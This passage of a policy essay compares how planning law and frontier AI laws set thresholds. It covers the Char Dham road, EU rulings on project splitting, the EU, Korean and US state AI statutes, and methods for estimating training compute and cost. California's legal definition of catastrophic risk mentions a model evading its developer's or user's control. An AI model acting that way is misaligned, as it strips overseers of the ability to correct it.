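Landslides are common along the road, but the number caused by the project is harder to determine. Mey, Guntu and colleagues drove the 247 kilometres from Rishikesh to Joshimath after exceptionally heavy rain in autumn 2022 and recorded 309 landslides that had partly or fully blocked the road (*More than one landslide per road kilometer*, 2024). After accounting for slope, rainfall and rock type, they estimated that landslides were twice as frequent on widened stretches.

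The project's opponents often take this result to show more than it does. The only map of widened stretches available to the researchers showed work completed before the 2010 monsoon, more than six years before the government announced the Char Dham project. The study is good evidence that widening roads in these mountains leads to landslides, and a planner could have used such evidence to predict trouble, but it doesn't measure the effect of the project itself. The total of 309 landslides doesn't show an increase either, because other researchers had reported about 300 along the road more than a decade earlier.

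Scroll's *On the road to Chardham, a landslide every two kilometres* counted 164 landslides on about 300 kilometres between Rishikesh and Badrinath in late 2025. It had no earlier count for comparison, and some of the landslide zones are much older than the project, including one at Sirobagad that has been active since about 1920.

Individual slopes provide more direct evidence. On the route from Tanakpur to Pithoragarh, the expert committee found that 102 of the 174 slopes cut for the project had become prone to landslides. It also described Tota Ghati, an 8-kilometre stretch, as stable until the work began. An official of the state highway corporation told Scroll that cutting the mountain had triggered landslides. It is reasonable to conclude that the project caused some of the landslides, though nobody has reliably estimated what share.

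### The Silkyara tunnel

On 12 November 2023, a section of the Silkyara tunnel, part of the Char Dham project, collapsed and trapped 41 workers for 17 days. All survived. According to The Tribune's *Silkyara collapse shows overhaul must in infra works, says report*, an early investigation criticised the lack of geological study but did not identify the cause.

A government panel was much harsher in its final report. ThePrint's *Govt panel puts Silkyara tunnel collapse onus on NHIDCL, contractor* (2024) reports that the panel blamed the highway corporation, the contractor and the supervising engineers. The consultants who planned the tunnel had not investigated the rock below the surface, and the contractor had assumed the rock was better than it was. There had already been 21 collapses in the tunnel in about four years.

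The panel found poor construction and monitoring, not a missing environmental assessment, and both could have happened even after an excellent assessment. An assessor might have demanded boreholes or might have neglected the danger, as assessors did in Sri Lanka. *Uttarakhand tunnel projects face safety scrutiny after accidents, unstable rock formations* (Sethi, 2026) reported that the tunnel was still a concern in August 2026, when it was about 74% complete and workers found three zones of loose rock.

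### The dispute since 2021

People still disagree about whether the government has kept to the court's conditions. In early 2026 two veteran politicians from rival parties, Murli Manohar Joshi and Karan Singh, asked ministers to cancel forest clearances for two remaining stretches. According to Hindustan Times' *MM Joshi raises Bhagirathi issue with ministers*, they argued that the expert committee had wanted one of these, the Netala bypass, cancelled. They also called for a single assessment of the combined disaster risk from all works in that protected zone.

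The government has accepted this kind of reasoning for dams in the same mountains. In May 2026 it told the Supreme Court that it would allow no new hydropower projects in the upper Ganga basin beyond seven already built or well advanced. It said two expert reviews had given too little weight to geological dangers, including cumulative ones (Hindustan Times, *No new hydel project on upper Ganga*, 2026).

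In July 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that developers must get environmental clearance before they start and, except in existing cases, can no longer get it afterwards, according to Hindustan Times' *SC mandates prior green nod for all projects* (2026). The ruling closes that loophole but does not address roads split into sections that are each too short to need clearance.

### European rulings on numerical thresholds

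European judges have been stricter about combined effects. The EU directive lets governments set their own thresholds for projects on the second of its two lists, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has limited how far those thresholds can exempt projects.

In *Kraaijeveld* (C-72/95), decided in 1996, a Dutch company objected to a dyke that would cut off its access to the river. Dutch law required an assessment only for dykes at least 5 kilometres long with a cross-section of at least 250 square metres. The court ruled that a government may not set a threshold so high that, in practice, it exempts all projects of a certain type in advance, unless those projects, viewed as a whole, are unlikely to have significant effects. It also ruled that the directive covers changes to existing dykes as well as new ones.

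*Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), decided in 1999, concerned Ireland's use of size alone to decide which farming, forestry and peat-cutting projects to assess. For peat, the threshold was 50 hectares, so a company could dig up a rare 40-hectare bog without an assessment. The court held that even a small project can do significant harm in a sensitive place. Ireland's rules also let a group of small projects all escape assessment even when their combined effects were likely to be significant. In 2008 the court applied the same principle to Madrid's ring road, which the city had rebuilt as a series of separate projects.

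The most recent of these cases, *WertInvest* (C-575/21), concerned a hotel and apartment development in Vienna's historic centre, a World Heritage Site. Austrian law required an assessment for an urban development only if it covered at least 15 hectares and had more than 150,000 square metres of floor space. The project was well below both limits, at about 1.55 hectares and about 89,000 square metres, but it included a tower that could affect views across the old city.

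In May 2023 the court ruled that Austria could not make assessment depend on these thresholds. Few projects in a built-up city cover 15 hectares, and the limits took no account of the site. The court also ruled that authorities may not permit individual buildings within a larger development before completing any necessary assessment or screening of the whole development. Otherwise a developer could start on the first building while officials were still considering the rest.

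Numerical thresholds remain legal in Europe, but a developer who relies on a national one may learn years later that it was invalid. The company in Vienna applied for its building permit in 2018 and was still in court in 2023. Governments can reduce this risk by adding a rule for sensitive places and screening projects below the threshold. These steps take developers some time at the start but make a successful lawsuit less likely.

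### Counting linked projects together

The most direct way to prevent splitting is to add up the parts. A rule could combine all housing that the same company, or companies under common control, proposes within 1 kilometre and five years. The two applications for 120 homes each would then count as 240 homes and need an assessment.

Developers can get around each part of such a rule. They can sell half the land to a friendly firm, leave a field between the two halves, or wait until the sixth year. Drafters can make this harder by also considering whether the project's parts share an access road, a drain or a power connection. Laws on AI training need a similar rule for deciding which computing work counts toward one model.

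The usual test for a road section is whether it would be useful if nobody built the others. The Indian minister's answer about start and end points relied on this test, which has some merit, since a village benefits from 16 kilometres of better road even if the next 16 stay narrow. But a usefulness test alone doesn't prevent splitting. US federal highway rules also require the section under study to be long enough for officials to consider environmental matters on a broad scale, and forbid choices that would rule out alternatives for later sections. On a mountain road with too few places to dump spoil, a 16-kilometre section would have trouble meeting the length requirement.

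The main drawback of combining projects is delay at the beginning. A developer who has planned only the first half of an estate must either wait until the second half is clear or assess a rough version of it and update the study later. Combining projects also creates uncertainty when neighbouring developers are unrelated. If two such firms each propose 120 homes, adding them together puts the whole burden on whichever applies second and encourages both to rush. It is fairer to combine projects automatically only when they have a common owner or depend on each other, and to let officials consider the effects of unrelated neighbouring projects during screening.

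### Counting extensions with the original

A developer can also split a project over time, by starting small and expanding. Suppose a quarry needs an assessment once it exceeds 25 hectares. It opens at 10 hectares and grows by 4 every two years. If the law applies the threshold to each extension separately, the quarry can keep growing this way without an assessment. Applying the threshold to the total area would trigger one at the fourth extension, when the quarry reaches 26 hectares.

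An English court ruled in 2009 that screening thresholds must apply to the whole enlarged development, not just the extension. By contrast, the EU's entry for dams counts only new or additional water, though smaller enlargements can still go to screening.

Counting the total can make an owner wait a year for a 4-hectare extension. It can also discourage improvements, such as a larger settling pond that would keep mud out of a river. The law can reduce these problems by restarting the count after each full assessment and by exempting repairs and safety works that add no capacity. Counting the total also requires reliable records. If the authority doesn't know how large the quarry was in 2010, the owner and the neighbours can argue about the starting point for months.

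### Screening below the threshold

Screening deters trimming better than counting rules do. If schemes of 50 to 149 homes need screening, a developer who cuts a scheme from 160 homes to 149 avoids the automatic assessment but still has to persuade an official that the site is safe, so the developer gains much less by dropping the 11 homes.

Every developer in that range has to wait for a decision, normally up to 90 days in the EU, even though many of their projects are harmless. Some will have to buy the land before they know the result. Officials can shorten the wait by publishing a list of features that normally lead to an assessment, such as a flood zone or a slope above a certain angle, so that developers can check for themselves first.

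Screening stops developers from splitting projects only if the officer reviewing one part knows about the others. An officer who sees an application for 120 homes may not know that a colleague has the application for the other half of the project. A public register listing applications by owner and location would cost little and expose most simple cases, but not those where the developer submits the second half years later.

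### Designation powers

No counting rule prevents every way of avoiding a threshold, so many laws let an authority require more scrutiny of a project below it. In England, for example, the minister can order screening of such a project. The UK government's planning policy for energy projects also covers solar farms and other renewable power stations that are below the normal size but have been directed into the national process.

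Officials designate only a few projects, so most developers lose no time. But the possibility of designation leaves every developer below the threshold uncertain until the authority can no longer step in. A bank may hesitate to lend if a minister could order a year-long study after building has begun. The law can limit this uncertainty by requiring developers to give notice of their plans and allowing the authority, say, 30 days to respond. After that, the authority could act only if the developer had hidden something important.

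The power also works only if the official who holds it is willing to use it. The Char Dham road was a government project that the prime minister had launched, so a minister was unlikely to demand an assessment that the rules did not require. Drafters can instead give the power to an independent body, or let residents ask for a decision and appeal if the authority refuses. Whoever holds the power has to use it early. Indian courts ordered a study of the whole road, but more than two years passed between the first complaint to the tribunal and the committee's report, and contractors kept cutting the slopes in the meantime.

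## Where laws on frontier AI draw the line

Frontier AI laws use many of the same tools as planning rules, including numerical thresholds, designation powers and scheduled reviews. As of December 2026, such laws are in force in the European Union, South Korea and California, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All five base their thresholds on training compute, and all but the European one set the level at 10^26 FLOP. They differ much more in what they require of a company that crosses the threshold.

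### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, but the provider can contest this. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue in the notice that its model is an exception. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. European environmental law has no such procedure for projects on its first list, such as large dams.

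The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, its training data, its results on standard tests and the number of people and businesses that use it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, lists this power among the main differences between European and American rules. The three US state laws have no equivalent.

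The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. As of July 2026, the Commission had not changed it. The Commission also publishes guidelines on which computing counts towards the total.

Providers of models above the threshold must, among other duties, test them by trying to make them behave dangerously. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

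### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, a company whose AI system exceeds a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks throughout its life. The company must also set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

The Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without a vote in the National Assembly. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights. The resulting trigger is one of the narrowest for AI, although the country requires a disaster assessment for a building site of half a hectare. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

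### The American order of 2023

The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Seveso III similarly sets a much lower limit for phosgene than for petrol. The commerce secretary could change both of the order's thresholds.

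The order required companies to report test results but not to carry out any particular test. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026). The state laws kept the 10^26 threshold but not the lower one for biological models.

### California's vetoed bill and the word "and"

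California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered only models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The bill imposed duties on developers, companies that rent out computing power, and auditors. According to CSIS, one of its most controversial provisions required developers to have a "kill switch" that could shut a model down completely.

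Joining two tests with "and" exempts every model that fails either one. This reduces needless assessments but misses more models that should be assessed, while "or" has the opposite effect. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly used "or" with the same two figures, and another, HB 3506, used only the $100 million test.

The effect of "and" also changes as computing becomes cheaper. If p is the market price of one operation, a training run costs $100 million when it reaches $100 million ÷ p operations. The compute a model needs before the law covers it is therefore:

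with "and": the larger of 10^26 and $100 million ÷ p

with "or": the smaller of 10^26 and $100 million ÷ p

| Price of 10^18 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Threshold with "and" | Threshold with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| $1.00 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $0.50 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $0.10 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^26 |

If a law applies only when both the compute and cost tests are met, the compute test no longer affects who is covered once the price of compute falls below $1 for 10^18 operations. Each further fall in price then raises the amount of compute needed to trigger the law, without any amendment. Inflation has the opposite effect on a cost threshold for construction, bringing smaller projects under it.

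Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that its requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

The first objection, that size thresholds miss some cases, is fair, but it doesn't explain why Newsom signed a law with the same 10^26 test a year later. The new law dropped the cost test, which widened coverage slightly, but it still left out the small, specialised models he had worried about. The bigger change was that its duties were much lighter. This addressed the complaints of AI companies, which had strongly opposed SB 1047, more than it addressed Newsom's.

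### How SB 53 became narrower

The new law, SB 53, is formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It also became weaker in the legislature. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the July 2025 version, which would have required large developers to publish detailed protocols for testing their models and reducing catastrophic risks. That version also required outside audits and let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed these last two provisions before the final vote. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of the bill, dates the main Assembly amendments to 5 September 2025.

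Under the final text of SB 53, reproduced by the legal database AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only the legislature can change the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These criteria are close to those that suit any threshold, but even a good recommendation has no effect until legislators act on it. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028.

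### California's two tiers

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and other major changes the developer makes to an existing model, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

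When a smaller frontier developer releases a model, it must publish seven facts:

- the company's website
- a way to contact the company
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

None of these thresholds measures danger. Smaller developers must also report serious safety incidents, tell the truth about catastrophic risk, and protect employees who raise concerns.

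A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds to that risk, and how it protects the model from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

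The large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. These internal-use summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before anyone outside has access to it.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to publish the seven required facts breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. New York and Illinois wrote their main penalty clauses the same way.

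*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law's general approach. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they say. The report argues that California's early decisions will affect how the state manages AI risk for years. These decisions include which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

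The law relies more on trust than on verification. It gives officials no general power to inspect or test a model and requires no outside audit, so they have to depend on the company's own documents, incident reports, and employees who come forward. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

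### New York

New York's law closely follows California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original defined a covered developer partly by its spending on compute. The amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. An early version of the bill required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement after fierce opposition.

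The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. New York also requires large developers to file a statement identifying their main owners and contacts, and they may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without one. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

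A new office in the state's financial regulator will run the system, and the companies covered will pay for it. The office can write rules to implement the law and require those companies to report or publish more information. The law does not expressly let it change the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds, so it cannot extend the law to other companies.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois went further with SB 315, which passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. A legal briefing on Mondaq reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill and that all three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice means every major developer in the world.

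The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue tests as California and New York. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and make no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

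The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's requirements for safety frameworks and transparency, but does not have to test the model. The auditor should notice if a company skips a thorough test for help with biological weapons that it promised in its framework, but a company that promised only a superficial test can carry that out and receive a good report. The audit is still useful because a false claim of compliance is hard to detect from a company's website.

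The Illinois law requires large developers to register and pay fees from January 2027 but does not require a safety framework until 2028. State officials will recommend changes to the law each year from 2029, but only the legislature can change the thresholds.

Michigan is considering a bill that would require audits, and Massachusetts is considering one that would only require companies to disclose whether they had used outside evaluators. A December 2025 executive order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies must still comply with state laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

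### A secret test of cyber abilities

The federal government has no compute threshold of its own. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. According to CSIS, this led the White House to consider requiring a review of such models before release, but it settled on a voluntary review.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, uses a capability trigger, a rule that applies once tests show that a model can do certain dangerous things. Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests for advanced cyber abilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to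 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The order bars using these provisions to require a licence or approval for new models.

A test of what a model can do measures danger much more directly than the size of its training run does. It could cover a small model with unusual hacking skills and leave out a large, harmless one. However, a developer cannot calculate the result in advance, and nobody outside the government can check whether officials apply the test consistently. The order's test also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

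Officials finished the details by early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they were still confidential. Companies do not have to say whether they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was productive.

On 29 September, six AI companies also signed a one-page White House accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that they agreed to adopt safety policies with risk reviews, audits and outside evaluations. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no requirement to publish audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes.

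### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 23 July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make some of this compulsory. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, the bill again defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to undergo an independent audit every year and publish information about each model's risks.

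One of the bill's supporters, Representative Scott Franklin, said that tying coverage to research and development spending would spare smaller innovators, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. It also changes which rich companies the law covers. Suppose three companies have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations:

| Company | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Large in California? | Large under the bill? |
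|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with its first product | $40 million | $60 million | $2 billion | No | Yes |
| Research laboratory with no product | None | None | $2 billion | No | No |
| Established software company | $600 million | $1.5 billion | $400 million | Yes | No |

The spending test covers the start-up, whose model could be as dangerous as any other developer's. But because the bill joins its tests with "and", the main duties still don't apply to the laboratory, even though it has spent as much as the start-up. Joining the revenue and spending tests with "or" would cover all three.

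According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would also let the government issue an emergency order restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Each violation could cost up to $10 million per day.

The July version would have stopped states from imposing new obligations in areas such as audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would allow stricter state laws. The full text was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

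The FRONTIER Act has not become law and will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress after winning the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of both parties support some rules for frontier models, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the rules' scope and timing as uncertain, because any bill also needs the Republican president's support or enough votes to override a veto.

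A stricter bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would use a compute threshold to trigger a full assessment. Every developer above the threshold would have to submit its models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress has not passed the bill.

### Assessment or disclosure

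Experts describe the state laws differently. CSIS lists risk assessment among the duties common to all nine frameworks in its comparison, whereas the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that law's requirements as disclosure and transparency obligations. The wording of SB 53 is closer to the Forum's description. It requires a large developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, to do what it has promised, and to publish a summary. It sets no minimum standard for the assessment, so how rigorous the assessment must be depends on what the developer has promised.

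The European and South Korean laws directly impose a duty to assess, so a company cannot reduce it by writing a modest framework. In the three American states, large developers have an indirect duty, and they largely choose what it requires through the frameworks they write. Smaller frontier developers there only have to disclose and report. None of the laws requires a company to wait for official approval before it trains or releases a model. In this respect they are weaker than environmental assessment, where the authority must consider the report before deciding whether the project can go ahead.

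| Instrument and who it covers | Publish | Report to government | Assess | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: over 10^25 FLOP, or designated | Summary of training data | Crossing the threshold; serious incidents | Required directly | Not required |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act: 10^26 FLOP and other conditions | Nothing under the compute rule | Results of safety work | Required directly | Not required |
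| California, SB 53: over 10^26 and $500 million revenue | Safety framework; risk summary for each model | Incidents within 15 days; risks from internal use | As the company's framework provides | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act: same tests, from 2027 | Same as California | Incidents within 72 hours; risks from internal use; ownership | As the company's framework provides | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315: same tests, from 2027 | Risk summary for each model; safety framework from 2028 | Incidents within 72 hours; risks from internal use; ownership | As the company's framework provides | Yearly from 2028, on compliance |
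| All three states: over 10^26, lower revenue | Seven basic facts | Incidents | Not required | Not required |
| US order of June 2026: classified cyber test | Nothing | Voluntary early access | By the government, if the company agrees | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill: over 10^26, $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending | Risk information for each model; audit summary | Incidents; unredacted reports | Under the company's plan for severe risks | Yearly |

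## Counting the compute and cost of a training run

Developers have to calculate how many operations went into a model, because no meter in a data centre shows the total. They can work from the model's design or from the hardware that trained it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both methods and list which computing to include. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

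### Two ways to get the same number

For most language models, a developer can estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Text counts each time the model goes through it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer made 164 training passes through 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

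The hardware method needs no information about the model:

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

The share of peak is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. It uses 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. The chips average 40% of that speed, and the run lasts 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

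from the model: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

from the hardware: 30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,000,000 = 9.6 × 10^25

This run uses almost ten times the European threshold and is 4% below the American states' threshold of 10^26. The company then trains the model further to follow instructions and solve harder problems. If that takes 5% more compute, the total is 1.05 × 9.6 × 10^25 = 1.008 × 10^26, which exceeds the states' threshold. The extra 5% is equivalent to training on 2 trillion more tokens.

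Because California's SB 53 counts the compute used in later fine-tuning toward its threshold, a company that planned the fine-tuning at the outset may be covered from the first day. The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, applies to a developer that has started training and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

Real estimates seldom match this closely. Erben and colleagues compared estimates for 23 models and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

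Some of the difference comes from the model's design, because the factor of 6 assumes that every parameter is used for every token, while a "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of them. A developer who counts all the parameters of such a model will overestimate the compute, perhaps several times over. Hardware records can also overstate the compute, because they include work that the law may leave out, such as calculations that the chips repeat to save memory.

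Using the wrong peak speed can also distort the estimate. Many chips run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer who trains with the less precise numbers but enters the peak speed for the more precise ones, and assumes the same share of peak, would report about half the true total.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two. If the hardware estimate for the example run were 1.4 times the estimate from the model, it would be 1.34 × 10^26 and the geometric mean would be 1.14 × 10^26, which would put the run above the American threshold before any later training.

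The Commission lets providers choose their own method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. For the example run, the true figure could then be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26. The American state laws do not prescribe a method or a margin of error. Two engineers acting in good faith could therefore disagree about whether the example model is covered, though most models will be far enough from the threshold for this not to matter.

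In Europe, the provider must make its first estimate before the main training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep monitoring the total during training and for as long as it develops the model. A notification must give the total to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it.

### What the run costs

The example run uses 30,000 chips for about 2,222 hours each, or about 67 million chip-hours in total. At $2 a chip-hour, it costs about $133 million. The cost drops below $100 million once the price per chip is under $1.50 an hour, which takes about 15 months if prices fall by 20% a year.

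The price of a chip-hour can decide whether a run is covered by a law that combines a compute threshold with a spending threshold, as California's vetoed SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act did. With the extra 5%, the example run takes 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million at $2 each, so it would meet both thresholds. A company that did the same work at $1.40 per chip-hour would spend $98 million and be exempt, although its model would be just as capable.

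The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would also have raised its $100 million threshold each year in line with consumer prices. Consumer prices are a poor guide to the price of computing. With 3% inflation, the threshold would rise to $103 million while the cost of a given run was falling, so slightly more models would fall outside the law.

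Whether a run meets a spending threshold also depends on how efficiently the company uses its chips. If engineers raised the chips' speed from 40% to 55% of their peak, the main run would need only 48 million chip-hours and would cost $97 million at $2 per chip-hour. A spending threshold may therefore cover a wasteful company but not an efficient one that performs the same number of operations, while a compute threshold would treat them alike.

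### Which costs to include

Many large developers own their chips, so they never receive a bill for a training run. Suppose a company pays $30,000 for each chip and uses it around the clock for four years. Each chip then costs about $0.86 an hour, and electricity, buildings and maintenance might add $0.40. The company would record a cost of about $84 million for the main run, compared with $133 million for a company that rents its chips.

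SB 1047 avoided this difference by pricing all computing at average cloud rates at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of the RAISE Act, did nearly the same. Fixing the price at the start lets a company work out in advance whether the law will apply. But cloud companies often give large customers discounts, so the average depends on which prices the developer uses. New York addressed this by specifying "published" prices, which an earlier State Senate draft had not done.

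The same draft had counted compute "used in training a model", which could include abandoned attempts. The later text counted only the final training run. To see how much this can matter, suppose the company in the example also spends $60 million on computing for failed runs and experiments, $80 million on staff and $20 million on data. Its model costs:

| What the law counts | At $2 a chip-hour | At $1.40 a chip-hour |
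|---|---|---|
| Final run only | $133 million | $93 million |
| All computing | $193 million | $135 million |
| All development costs | $293 million | $235 million |

There are good reasons to leave most of these costs out of a threshold for a single model. A failed run costs money without making the finished model more capable. Experiments and researchers often serve several models, so the company would have to divide their cost among them and could do so in a way that keeps a model below the threshold. Salaries also vary between countries for reasons unrelated to how dangerous a model is.

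The narrow definition, which counts only the final training run, is unclear when training happens in stages. A company could argue that reinforcement learning after the main run is separate. A law that uses this definition should therefore include every later stage that changes the released model.

A broad total makes more sense for a developer-based trigger, such as the FRONTIER Act's test of $1 billion in AI spending over three years, because the company doesn't have to assign each salary to a model and its annual accounts already contain many of the figures. New York no longer needs any of these definitions because the 2026 amendment removed its dollar-cost test, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

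### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The Commission's general rule is that a provider should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The Commission treats everything the provider does to the model after the main training run starts as work on the same model, so releasing an update doesn't reset the count.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The attempts can use much of the computing. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so if the example model generates 6 trillion tokens in its attempts, it uses 4.8 × 10^24 operations. That accounts for the 5% that takes it over the American threshold, even without counting the operations used to adjust its parameters. A developer who applies the factor of 6 only to the original training text will miss this 5%.

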